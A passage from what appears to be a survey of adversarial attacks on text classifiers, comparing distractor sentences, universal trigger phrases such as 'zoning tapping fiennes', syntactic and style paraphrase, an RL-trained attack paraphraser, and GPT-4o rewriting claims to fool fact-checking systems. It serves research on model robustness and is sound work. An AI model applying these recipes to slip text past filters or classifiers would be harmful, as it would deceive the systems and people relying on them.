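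Li, Zhang and colleagues checked labels with human judges, but only on AG News. The judges agreed with the dataset's label for 68.0% of CLARE's texts, 70.1% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals, so CLARE's insertions and merges seem to have rarely changed a news story's topic. However, the check used 300 texts that both CLARE and TextFooler had attacked successfully. It left out texts where only CLARE succeeded, which is where its additional operations matter most. The check also doesn't resolve the MNLI example, because a single adjective is far more likely to change what a sentence implies than what a news story is about. Sentiment seems vulnerable too, as people recovered the correct label for only 55.4% of CLARE's texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

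### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

Adding a whole sentence can be safer than adding a word if the sentence has no bearing on the answer. Jia and Liang (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question, so it is not a text classifier in the usual sense.

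Their main method, AddSent, builds a distractor from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

1. Change names, numbers, nouns or adjectives so that the question asks about something else. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a false answer of the same general type as the correct one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
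4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent tries each approved version of the sentence at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures, the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence.

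People were much harder to distract. With one randomly chosen distractor, their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that could be taken as answering the question.

This weakness is called overstability, meaning that a model treats two different statements as the same. Substitution attacks test for oversensitivity, where a model treats two equivalent statements differently. The models seem to have selected passages that resembled the question and contained the right type of answer, regardless of whether they concerned the right company or year. They did better when the paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. In 41.5% of one model's successes, the paragraph shared four consecutive words with the question, compared with 21.0% of its failures.

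An advantage of this test over CLARE's insertions is that the correct answer normally stays the same, because the sentence containing it remains in the paragraph and the distractor is about something else. In a film review, however, an added sentence can become part of the opinion. The method would suit a classifier best when the label depends on one identifiable claim and the new sentence is clearly about something else.

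Retraining on distractors raised one model's F1 score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang placed the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, little better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) responded by varying the distractor's position and the false answers during training. Training on small gradient-based changes helped less. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that it raised BERT's scores on the distractor tests mostly by improving the model's ordinary performance.

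### Trigger phrases that work on any text

A distractor is written for one question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single phrase that would cause errors on many different inputs. For a trigger t, an input x and a wrong label ỹ, they minimised the average loss

E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

where t; x means the trigger followed by the input. The search starts with a phrase such as "the the the", uses gradients averaged over a batch of texts to choose better words, and repeats. Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the model.

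Wallace and colleagues attacked models older than BERT. Against an LSTM trained on SST film reviews, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" at the start of a review cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. They excluded words that appear in a sentiment lexicon, so the phrases contained no open praise or criticism. A reader would probably discard the first phrase as noise and give the review its original label, so these results are good evidence of real errors.

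On SNLI, a single word was enough. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis reduced one model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. To find out why, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, label) = log [p(w, label) / (p(w) p(label))]

The score is high when a word and a label occur together more often than expected by chance. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. Words chosen by this score alone also worked as triggers. One of them, "tv", reduced another model's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.45%. The models had learned which words tend to appear in contradictory hypotheses and could use those words to predict the label without properly comparing the two sentences.

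But "nobody" is also a negation, so some readers would take the ungrammatical sentence "nobody a man is sleeping" as a denial, which would make contradiction the right answer. "Tv" is better evidence of a shortcut because it doesn't negate anything, although it could still introduce something that the premise does not mention.

The same problem arises in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) found that triggers often reversed the claim's meaning. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes this study, gives the example of "none", which turned supported claims into ones that the evidence refuted. Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second model to the search to penalise triggers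 that changed what the claim implied. They then used GPT-2, a language model, to write new claims that contained the triggers and kept the intended label. The fact checker still performed 23.8% worse on these claims than on the originals.

### More natural triggers

A filter could easily catch "zoning tapping fiennes" because its words are rare. They occur an average of 14 times in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, searched instead through the outputs of a text generator, which kept the phrases closer to normal English.

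Their triggers were slightly weaker but still cut accuracy sharply. "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive SST reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%, compared with 15.51% for a trigger from the earlier method. "Combined energy efficiency" reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 19.96%. Neither phrase gives an opinion of a film, so adding ordinary words with no obvious connection to sentiment can override a review's content. A test that only swaps words within the review would not reveal this.

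Triggers found on the LSTM also lowered BERT's accuracy, by about 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones, from a little over 90% in both cases.

Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts seemed natural, and 44.27% of the answers were yes, compared with 22.84% for the earlier triggers and 83.11% for unaltered text. They did not ask whether the label was still correct. It probably was for film reviews, but on SNLI one trigger put "some black women taking the photo last month" in front of every hypothesis, and accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 0.00%. Most premises mention no such photo, so the new hypothesis no longer follows from them and the model's changed answer was usually correct. A more natural trigger can therefore be less valid, because readers can ignore gibberish but will take a meaningful phrase as part of the text.

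This problem is more obvious in a 2026 follow-up, *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues. It combined the 2019 search with a filter for common grammatical patterns and a fluency score from GPT-2. With triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", accuracy on positive SST sentences fell from 91% to as low as 4%. But that phrase is itself strongly negative, and a reader who saw it before a favourable review would find the text contradictory. Adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy to 38%.

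The trigger failed on some sentences that move from criticism to praise, such as one describing a film as "frustrating and still oddly likable". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier gives more weight to what follows a word like "but" or "still". If so, even the classifier's correct answers may depend on a local cue.

The study provides little evidence about current classifiers. It does not name the target model's architecture and cites nothing published after 2021, so the experiments may be older than its date suggests. Much of the later research on triggers concerns other systems. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) describes work on triggers for models controlled through prompts, and its own triggers make large language models less useful rather than changing a classifier's label.

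Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained their classifier on texts with triggers, generating new triggers after each round. Accuracy on attacked negative sentences rose from 3% (12% in the paper's abstract) to 49%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 82% to 84%. The gain is hard to interpret because the training rewarded the classifier for disregarding open praise at the start of a text, and in a real review such praise is part of the opinion.

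## What do paraphrase and style change find?

Adding a trigger phrase or a distractor sentence leaves the original text in place, but a paraphrase attack uses a language model or translation system to rewrite the whole sentence. The wording, syntax, order and length can all change at once. For example, "The young cast carried the whole film with warmth, wit and grace" might become "Warmth, wit and grace from its young cast carry the film". No substitution attack can produce this version, which is a word shorter, has a different subject and begins with the praise.

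A paraphrase attack usually generates complete candidate texts, discards any that fail a similarity check and submits the rest to the classifier. It can't easily build up a text one change at a time, as a word-swap attack does, because a half-rewritten sentence is not worth testing. Its success therefore depends heavily on how many candidates it can try and how much they differ from one another. When a candidate fools the classifier, several things have changed at once, so the result alone does not show which change caused the error.

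### Choosing the new syntax

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a network to paraphrase a sentence using a given syntax. Training required many pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures, so they used a collection of over 50 million pairs made by back-translation. The Czech half of a Czech-English corpus was machine-translated into English, and each result was paired with the original English. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of each sentence, and the network learned to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the second one's structure.

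A user only has to supply a template, which is the top two levels of the parse tree. For "She drove home", that is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full parse, and another writes a sentence to fit it. Given a template that begins with a prepositional phrase, the networks turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The target model classified the original correctly and the paraphrase wrongly. Because the words are almost the same, this is good evidence that the error depends mainly on word order.

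Iyyer and colleagues compared paraphrases made from ten randomly chosen templates with the ten most probable outputs of a back-translation system. They tested an LSTM that reads text in both directions on SST film reviews and on SICK, where the task is to classify whether one short sentence follows from another. A text counted as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong.

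| Dataset | Source of paraphrases | Texts broken | Broken after retraining on such paraphrases | Adversarial examples that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | templates | 41.8% | 31.4% | 77.1% |
| SST | back-translation | 20.2% | 20.0% | 68.1% |
| SICK | templates | 33.8% | 19.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | back-translation | 20.4% | 11.2% | 81.0% |

The denominator for the shares of broken texts is all held-out texts, including those the classifier already got wrong. Its accuracy on SST was about 83%, so the 41.8% share there corresponds to an attack success rate of roughly 50%.

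This comparison is fairly even, because both methods had ten attempts, neither used the classifier's answers to choose its candidates, and crowd workers labelled 100 adversarial examples from each. The main difference was how varied the attempts were. In a separate test, 28.7% of back-translations kept the template of the original sentence, and most of their changes were to individual words, such as "weakness" for "frailty". The results therefore suggest that new syntax exposes errors that the word changes from back-translation do not. Iyyer and colleagues did not test word-swap attacks, which search for the most damaging words, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

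Forcing a sentence into a new structure can also remove content. One review called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style", and its paraphrase began "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style". The paraphrase dropped "moody" and "heartbreaking" and replaced the film with "he". Crowd workers who rated a sample of paraphrases judged that 18.3% of those made from templates were not paraphrases at all, close to the 17.7% for those made by back-translation.

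Retraining on paraphrases generated from the templates made the classifier more robust without reducing its accuracy on unaltered text. But the test used the same templates as the training, and Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge that it provides little evidence about other kinds of syntax.

### Small rewrites

A developer who has thousands of adversarial paraphrases may still not know what to fix. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, therefore turned them into search-and-replace rules. They generated paraphrases by translating each sentence into Portuguese and French and back, and gave each one a score:

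S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation models assign to x′ as a back-translation of x. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, this probability is split among them. The score therefore divides P(x′ | x) by P(x | x), the probability of getting x itself back, so that scores are comparable between sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues treated a paraphrase as equivalent if its score was at least 0.0008, a threshold they set from human judgements.

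They then derived the rules in four steps:

1. Compare each successful paraphrase with its original and extract the smallest change, such as "What" to "Which". Also propose versions that include a neighbouring word or its part of speech, such as "What" plus any noun.
2. Discard rules that produce an equivalent sentence less than 90% of the time. "What" to "Which" fails on its own because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
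3. Select a small set of rules that together cause errors on as many different texts as possible.
4. Have a person reject any rule that does not expose a real error.

The sentiment classifier was fastText, a simple model based on word vectors and trained on film reviews. Replacing "is" with "was" changed 4% of its correct predictions, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2%, and replacing phrases such as "The movie is" with "It is" changed 1%. Only the last replacement alters the length of the text. The other two are ordinary word swaps, so a system that can rewrite whole sentences may still find errors that a substitution attack could have found.

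People rewrite text more freely than automatic paraphrasing methods do. In a comparison on 100 reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues gave crowd workers ten attempts to change the classifier's prediction without changing the meaning. They told the workers after each attempt whether the prediction had changed. The workers' paraphrases differed from the originals by 43.3 characters on average, compared with 9.0 for the automatic ones. A separate group of workers judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning.

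| Who found a valid adversarial example | Share of 300 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Neither | 59% |
| Only the person | 15% |
| Only the automatic method | 16% |
| Both | 10% |

The two success rates are almost the same, at 25% and 26%, but most of the successes were on different texts. The two sides did not have exactly equal numbers of attempts, since the automatic method could try every paraphrase on its list, but the same validity test applied to both.

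Rules are also easy to turn into training data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied 16 accepted rules to the sentiment training set and retrained the classifier. On texts changed by those 16 rules, the only ones tested, its error rate fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. Its error rate on ordinary reviews did not change significantly.

*Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, a 2019 paper by Lei and colleagues, combines paraphrases of whole sentences with replacements of words and short phrases. It treats a text as a list of parts, each with several possible replacements, and looks for the combination

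l* = arg max Cᵧ(Tₗ(x)), with at most m parts changed

Here l records which replacement the attack uses for each part, Tₗ(x) is the resulting text, and Cᵧ is the classifier's output for the wrong label y that the attacker wants. There are too many combinations to test, so the attack searches greedily. The paper proves that a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if the problem is submodular, meaning that a change never helps more after other changes than before them. The earlier swaps, "youthful" and "movie", violate this condition because they lowered the classifier's confidence only when made together. The paper proves the condition only for two simplified networks, so the guarantee does not extend to models such as BERT.

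In one example, an LSTM classified a long, enthusiastic review of a dog groomer as positive with 100% probability. After the attack changed a single sentence, from "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below", the LSTM classified the review as negative, also with 100% probability. Hardly any reader would agree, so this looks like a real error. A fake-news example is harder to interpret because it combines rewritten sentences with new words, and the new version no longer mentions that the suspect tried to enter a house "through the back door".

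### From film review to tweet or scripture

Style is the way a text expresses its content, including its vocabulary and typical sentence patterns. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing a text's style would fool classifiers. Their attack, StyleAdv, uses an existing paraphraser called STRAP, which rewrites a sentence first in a neutral style and then in a chosen one. They used five styles: Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets.

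StyleAdv rewrites a text in all five styles and submits each version to the classifier. If several versions change the prediction, it keeps the one most similar to the original. If none does, it generates new versions with a different random seed, up to 50 queries. It sets no minimum similarity.

The table gives attack success rates for StyleAdv and, in brackets, for the syntactic paraphraser from Iyyer and colleagues. ALBERT, like DistilBERT, is a smaller variant of BERT.

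| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 91.47% (52.84%) | 95.51% (59.98%) | 96.21% (64.73%) |
| Hate speech | 51.25% (6.56%) | 59.03% (7.56%) | 31.00% (1.36%) |
| AG News | 58.36% (32.98%) | 80.70% (30.91%) | 89.54% (51.04%) |

Both attacks did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on abusive words that are hard to paraphrase away.

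The success rates on film reviews look much less impressive after the human check. Qi and colleagues sampled 200 SST-2 adversarial examples from each attack and asked three annotators per example whether it had the same sentiment as the original. By majority vote, 49.5% of StyleAdv's examples and 43% of the syntactic paraphraser's kept the original sentiment. If the first figure holds for StyleAdv's successful attacks on BERT, StyleAdv exposed a real error on about 45% of the reviews it attacked, not 91%. The other two datasets had no such check.

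*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which concerns attacks that plant hidden triggers in training data, suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's correct label.

The syntactic paraphraser's 43% is far below the 77.1% that Iyyer and colleagues reported for SST. Workers in the earlier study labelled each text on its own, while annotators in the later one compared it with the original. The target models and number of attempts also differed. Because validity rates depend on these conditions, figures from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks.

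Qi and colleagues gave every attack the same 50 queries and the same human check. But they compared StyleAdv only with other attacks that change whole sentences, so their results don't show whether it finds more than word swaps do. The role of style is also uncertain, because every rewrite changes words, order and length as well. A useful control would have been to give the attack 50 paraphrases in STRAP's neutral style.

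In one published example, a review described a film about "hell houses" as "an eye-opener" for anyone unfamiliar with them. The tweet version began "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea", and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative. Qi and colleagues say this version keeps the meaning. The review's positive judgment probably survives, but all five versions lost the phrase "hell houses", and the tweet version does not read much like a tweet. The classifier made an error, but it isn't clear that style caused it.

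Later attacks have used style transfer in other ways. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) mentions one that uses it to give a search algorithm more texts to choose from.

### Training a paraphraser to attack

The paraphrasers used by Iyyer and Qi and their colleagues learn nothing from a classifier's answers. In 2024, Roth and colleagues trained the paraphraser itself to cause errors. They began with a version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, which already knew how to paraphrase. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. (Later attacks can avoid this training by prompting a large language model to do the rewriting.)

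The score depends on how much a paraphrase x′ lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label y:

V(x, x′) = f(x)ᵧ − f(x′)ᵧ

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(α, η · δ(x, x′) · V(x, x′)))

Here δ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The multiplier η is 35, and the maximum reward α is 10. Suppose that a paraphrase meets every constraint and lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 (invented values). Its reward is 35 × 0.20 = 7. If it lowers the confidence to 0.40 instead, the product is 35 × 0.50 = 17.5, so the reward is capped at 10. If it breaks a constraint, the reward is 0, however far the confidence falls.

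A paraphrase can get the full reward without changing the label. The reward reaches its cap when confidence falls by about 0.29, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.65 is enough, even though the classifier is still right. At test time, however, Roth and colleagues count a success only if the label changes.

A paraphrase has to meet five constraints:

- A language model that judges contradictions gives less than a 20% probability that it contradicts the original.
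- Its sentence-embedding similarity to the original is at least 0.8.
- Another model gives at least a 50% probability that it is acceptable English.
- Its length is within 30 characters of the original's.
- It does not start or end with a contrast phrase such as "however", unless the original does.

The training objective adjusts the reward in two ways:

R(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − b(x) − β D_KL

The baseline b(x) is the average reward of the paraphrases generated for that text. Subtracting it trains the model on whether a paraphrase did better or worse than average, so a paraphrase that breaks a constraint counts against the model when others of the same text did well. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from the original paraphraser, and β is 0.4. This penalty helps keep the paraphrases coherent.

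At test time, the model generates 48 candidates for each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one meets the constraints and changes the label. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5%, with beam search used both before and after. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of financial news sentences, the rate rose from 11.3% to 88.1%. The targets were small BERT-type models, and the texts had at most 32 tokens. These rates come from the paper's tables, but its text gives 61.9% and 82.0% as the best results without explaining the difference.

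During training, the model learned tricks that have little to do with paraphrase, such as adding phone numbers, cutting sentences short, switching to French for a few words and writing that a film "fails to fail" to entertain. Roth and colleagues added the last two constraints after the model produced very short sentences and softened texts with words such as "nonetheless".

### How the meaning drifts

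A generated paraphrase can lose a fact even when it passes every automatic check. Roth and colleagues give the example "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million", which the classifier correctly labelled negative. They list six paraphrases that changed its answer to neutral. All six replace "decreased" with "were limited". Two keep both amounts, one shortens the second amount to "EUR 59.9", and three shorten it to "EUR 59".

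"Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59" literally describes an enormous rise. Most readers would guess that something was missing, but they couldn't recover the correct amount. The cut removes ten characters, within the permitted 30, and leaves most of the other words unchanged, which is probably why it passed the similarity check. TextFooler could not have made this cut, although it could have replaced "million" with another word.

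The two paraphrases that keep both amounts still describe a fall in sales, so the classifier seems to have made a real error on this text. Roth and colleagues also report that their model found an average of 27.6 successful paraphrases per text on this dataset, but that count may include damaged ones like "EUR 59".

Other changes affect which label is correct. The trained model rewrote a sentence about a company cutting up to ten jobs as "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs", which an investor could reasonably read as good news. It added "but there is something" to a criticism of a film's characters. Roth and colleagues observe that phrases like these recur across many texts, so the model had partly learned universal triggers instead of tailoring a paraphrase to each text.

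They also tested the method on questions labeled by the type of answer they need. One attack changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" and the classifier's label changed from "location" to "abbreviation". The new question seems to ask about a method, so "location" may no longer be correct, but "abbreviation" is wrong either way. The classifier made an error, but the new question is not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because its correct label has probably changed.

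In a human check on 41 financial sentences, 59% of the trained paraphraser's adversarial examples kept their label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-level attack. The three judges co-wrote the paper but did not know which method had produced each text. With so few original sentences, a nine-point difference is weak evidence that either method is better. Before training, the paraphraser kept the label every time but rarely fooled the classifier, so training it to cause errors clearly made it less likely to preserve the label.

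### Paraphrase against word swaps

Roth and colleagues ran their model against nine word-level attacks. The table shows five of the results, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Attack | Allowed changes | Rotten Tomatoes | Financial PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word swaps | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE | word swaps | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
| IGA (genetic) | word swaps | 86.9% (512) | 76.1% (860) |
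| Beam search with a language model | swaps, insertions and deletions | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Trained paraphraser | whole-sentence rewriting | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

The trained paraphraser did much better than the attacks with similar query counts and almost as well as the one that used the most queries. Every attack had to meet the same five constraints, so the result is not due to looser similarity thresholds. The word-level attacks also could not change stop words or change the same word twice.

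The query counts are less fair, because the 48 queries leave out those used in training. After each round of training on the film reviews, the method generated 48 candidates for each of 2,972 training texts to update the baseline. If it submitted them all to the classifier, each round took about 143,000 queries, and training could last for 100 rounds. The word-level attack that used the most queries needed about 350,000 for all 359 test reviews, so three rounds of training could use more than that. An attacker with many texts might save enough queries to make up for those used in training, but someone trying to get one message past a filter would not. Roth and colleagues also trained each version three times and kept the best on validation data, an advantage that the word-level attacks did not have.

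On the question dataset, the trained paraphraser had the highest success rate, 95.8% against BERT, compared with 91.2% for the most resource-intensive word-level attack. The paper gives only totals for each attack, so its results don't show how many texts the paraphraser succeeded on where word swaps failed.

A benchmark for Bangla appears to give the opposite ranking. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked five BERT-type sentiment classifiers on four datasets in *destroR*. The table shows success rates averaged over the five classifiers, and lists the most and least robust ones.

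| Attack | Average | MuRIL (most robust) | BanglishBERT (least robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 15.3% | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| Back-translation | 21.5% | 12.8% | 26.3% |
| TextFooler | 32.1% | 20.6% | 39.6% |
| BAE | 54.2% | 40.2% | 64.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the order to the stricter requirements on the rewriting attacks, which have to produce a fluent sentence with the same meaning. But the paraphrase and back-translation attacks made only one rewrite per text, without using the classifier's outputs, while TextFooler and BAE searched through many possible swaps.

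Before the attacks, Ahmed and colleagues adversarially trained three versions of each classifier, one on paraphrases, one on back-translations and the third on all the attack families together. Every version had therefore trained on rewrites, but only the third had trained on word swaps. This may have favoured the word-swap attacks, but it cannot explain the whole gap, because they also succeeded more often against the third version. There, paraphrase succeeded 14.1% of the time and back-translation 20.7%, compared with 30.9% for TextFooler and 51.7% for BAE. Rewriting also had low success rates in earlier tests on a single BanglaBERT model without adversarial training, about 13% for paraphrase and 14% to 18% for back-translation.

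Nobody checked whether the Bangla texts kept their labels. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people could barely recover the labels of BAE's English texts, so BAE's lead here may partly come from texts whose sentiment had changed or become unclear. The paraphrases have the same problem, and Ahmed and colleagues show one successful attack that changed the text's meaning.

They propose generating several rewrites of each text and keeping the most damaging one. If each rewrite had an independent 15.3% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 81% of the time. The gain would probably be much smaller, because paraphrases of the same sentence tend to be similar. Even with 48 candidates per review, the untrained paraphraser that Roth and colleagues started from succeeded on at most 30.6% of the film reviews.

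## Are classifiers built on large language models open to word swaps, to rewriting, or to both?

Nearly all the targets so far have been small models that researchers trained for one task. A large language model can classify a text without that training if someone prompts it for a label. Commercial models often return only the label, so an attacker doesn't see the probabilities that TextFooler and similar attacks rely on. If such an attack fails against a language model, the model may be robust, or the attack may have had too little information to find the model's errors.

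### New word swaps, old targets

Researchers still publish word-swap attacks, but they often test them on the same small models as before. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, prepared a dictionary of damaging swaps in advance. They repeatedly attacked film reviews that contained any of 200 common words and scored each replacement, partly by how often it changed the label. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", for example, scored high. On a new review, the attack applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label changes.

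Against BERT on IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 99.01% of the time with 106.73. The 27.49 figure excludes the queries used to build the dictionary and run 2,000 practice attacks. With a dictionary built on a similar model and no practice attacks, the attack still succeeded 97.73% of the time with 31.22 queries, so an attacker could do most of the preparation without querying the target.

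Most of these successes appear to be real errors by the classifier. Enhos and colleagues asked five English teachers to label 100 of the changed texts, and on average they gave 95.6 of them the original label. The teachers rated the similarity to the original at 3.6 out of 5 and often called the wording clunky. However, the BERT model was a fairly weak target because it had learned the task from only 1,000 reviews.

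*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) returns to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers before and after the attack, with BAE's result for comparison.

| Target and dataset | Before | After BAE | After GAversary | Words changed by GAversary | GAversary queries |
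|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 76.83% | 27.58% | 5.82% | 21.37% | 92 |
| LSTM, MR | 77.86% | 24.95% | 7.04% | 20.42% | 89 |
| BERT, MR | 84.24% | 36.49% | 19.51% | 20.74% | 133 |
| Convolutional network, AG News | 91.57% | 73.93% | 56.89% | 13.10% | 204 |
| LSTM, AG News | 91.63% | 73.53% | 62.08% | 12.74% | 205 |
| BERT, AG News | 95.14% | 81.55% | 73.17% | 12.26% | 218 |

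GAversary did more damage than BAE in every row, but it has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint and changed nearly twice as many words. Singh and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered texts, and note mistakes such as "per" in place of "the". In 2019, TextFooler had already cut BERT's accuracy on MR further than GAversary did while changing fewer words, although the two tests used different constraints.

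Neither of these studies attacked a large language model. Singh and colleagues mention newer language models only as a possible source of better replacement words. The results show that BERT-size classifiers remain easy to fool, but not whether the same is true of the large language models that have replaced some of them.

### Word swaps on language models

In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) used word swaps to attack two openly available language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The attack relied only on the models' written output, so they had each model state its confidence in words and used that in place of a probability.

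The model makes several guesses at the label and rates each one on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". Each rating is worth one to five points, and a label's share of all the points is its estimated probability. If "positive" has 72 points and "negative" has 8 (invented values), the estimate for "positive" is 72/80, or 0.9. The attack then works much like TextFooler. It selects up to five words at random, tries replacements from counter-fitted embeddings and keeps any swap that lowers the estimate.

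The table compares this attack with two other word-swap attacks. In the unguided attack, a language model proposes swaps without using the target's answers. SSPAttack uses the target's labels but not its confidence scores. It first changes many words to force an error, then restores as many of them as it can.

| Target and dataset | Accuracy before | Unguided swaps | SSPAttack | Guided by stated confidence |
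|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 90.56% | 2.22% | 9.73% | 19.73% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 61.62% | 0.33% | 26.71% | 30.74% |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 60.22% | 1.66% | 29.67% | 45.67% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 87.87% | 3.57% | 14.08% | 17.94% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 65.99% | not given | 20.00% | 38.33% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 59.92% | 1.22% | 30.99% | 39.26% |

The last three columns are attack success rates. On SST-2, the unguided and guided attacks on Llama-3-8B used 21 and 22 queries per text, but the guided attack succeeded about nine times as often. The two attacks also draw their words from different sources, so guidance may not explain the whole difference. The same models can look nearly immune to word swaps or clearly vulnerable to them, depending on how the swaps are chosen.

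Access to real probabilities may raise the rate much further. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran TextFooler with access to the probabilities of Llama 2-Chat, an older model of similar size, the attack succeeded on 85.79% of the SST-2 texts. Their test also had no five-word limit, so access to the probabilities may not explain the whole difference between the two rates.

The successes on StrategyQA in the table are less impressive than those on SST-2. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and both models answered only about 60% of them correctly before the attacks, not far above guessing. A model so unsure of its answer may change it after almost any edit. SST-2 is a stronger test because the models started at about 90% accuracy. The attacks succeeded least often there.

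The validity of the altered texts is also uncertain. The attack required a similarity score of at least 0.84 from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a threshold that lets many bad swaps through. In one example, the attack changed a film review's phrase "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama-3-8B changed its answer from positive to negative. Formento and colleagues present the altered text as still positive, but "refreshingly" expressed most of the praise, and without it a reader could reasonably be unsure of the label.

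### Rewriting claims to mislead fact-checking systems

The largest reported gap between rewriting and word-level attacks comes from systems that check political claims. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these systems in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. Each system searches for evidence on a claim, compares the two and answers "true" or "false". The output is like a classifier's, but errors can arise in the search as well as in the comparison.

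Three of the four systems use modern language models. Verifact combines Google searches with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, ICL combines them with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Perplexity's Sonar model searches the web as it answers. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is older and searches stored material by matching words. The test used 500 claims from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation.

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, rewrote each claim. After a failed attempt, a second copy of GPT-4o revised the instructions for the next one. The attack received only the classifier's label, "true" or "false", and could make at most 10 queries per claim. A simpler, non-iterative variant also allowed 10 attempts but never changed the instructions. Every rewrite had to pass two similarity thresholds, a check by GPT-4o that the central assertion was the same, and a check by GPT-4o-mini that the text was coherent.

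Bethany and colleagues compared this with TextFooler, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and CLARE. The table shows the best of those four attacks against each system. Its last column gives the result of a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies every claim before the system checks it.

| System | Accuracy before | Best of the four baselines | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | With simplification |
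|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% (TextFooler) | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% (CLARE) | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
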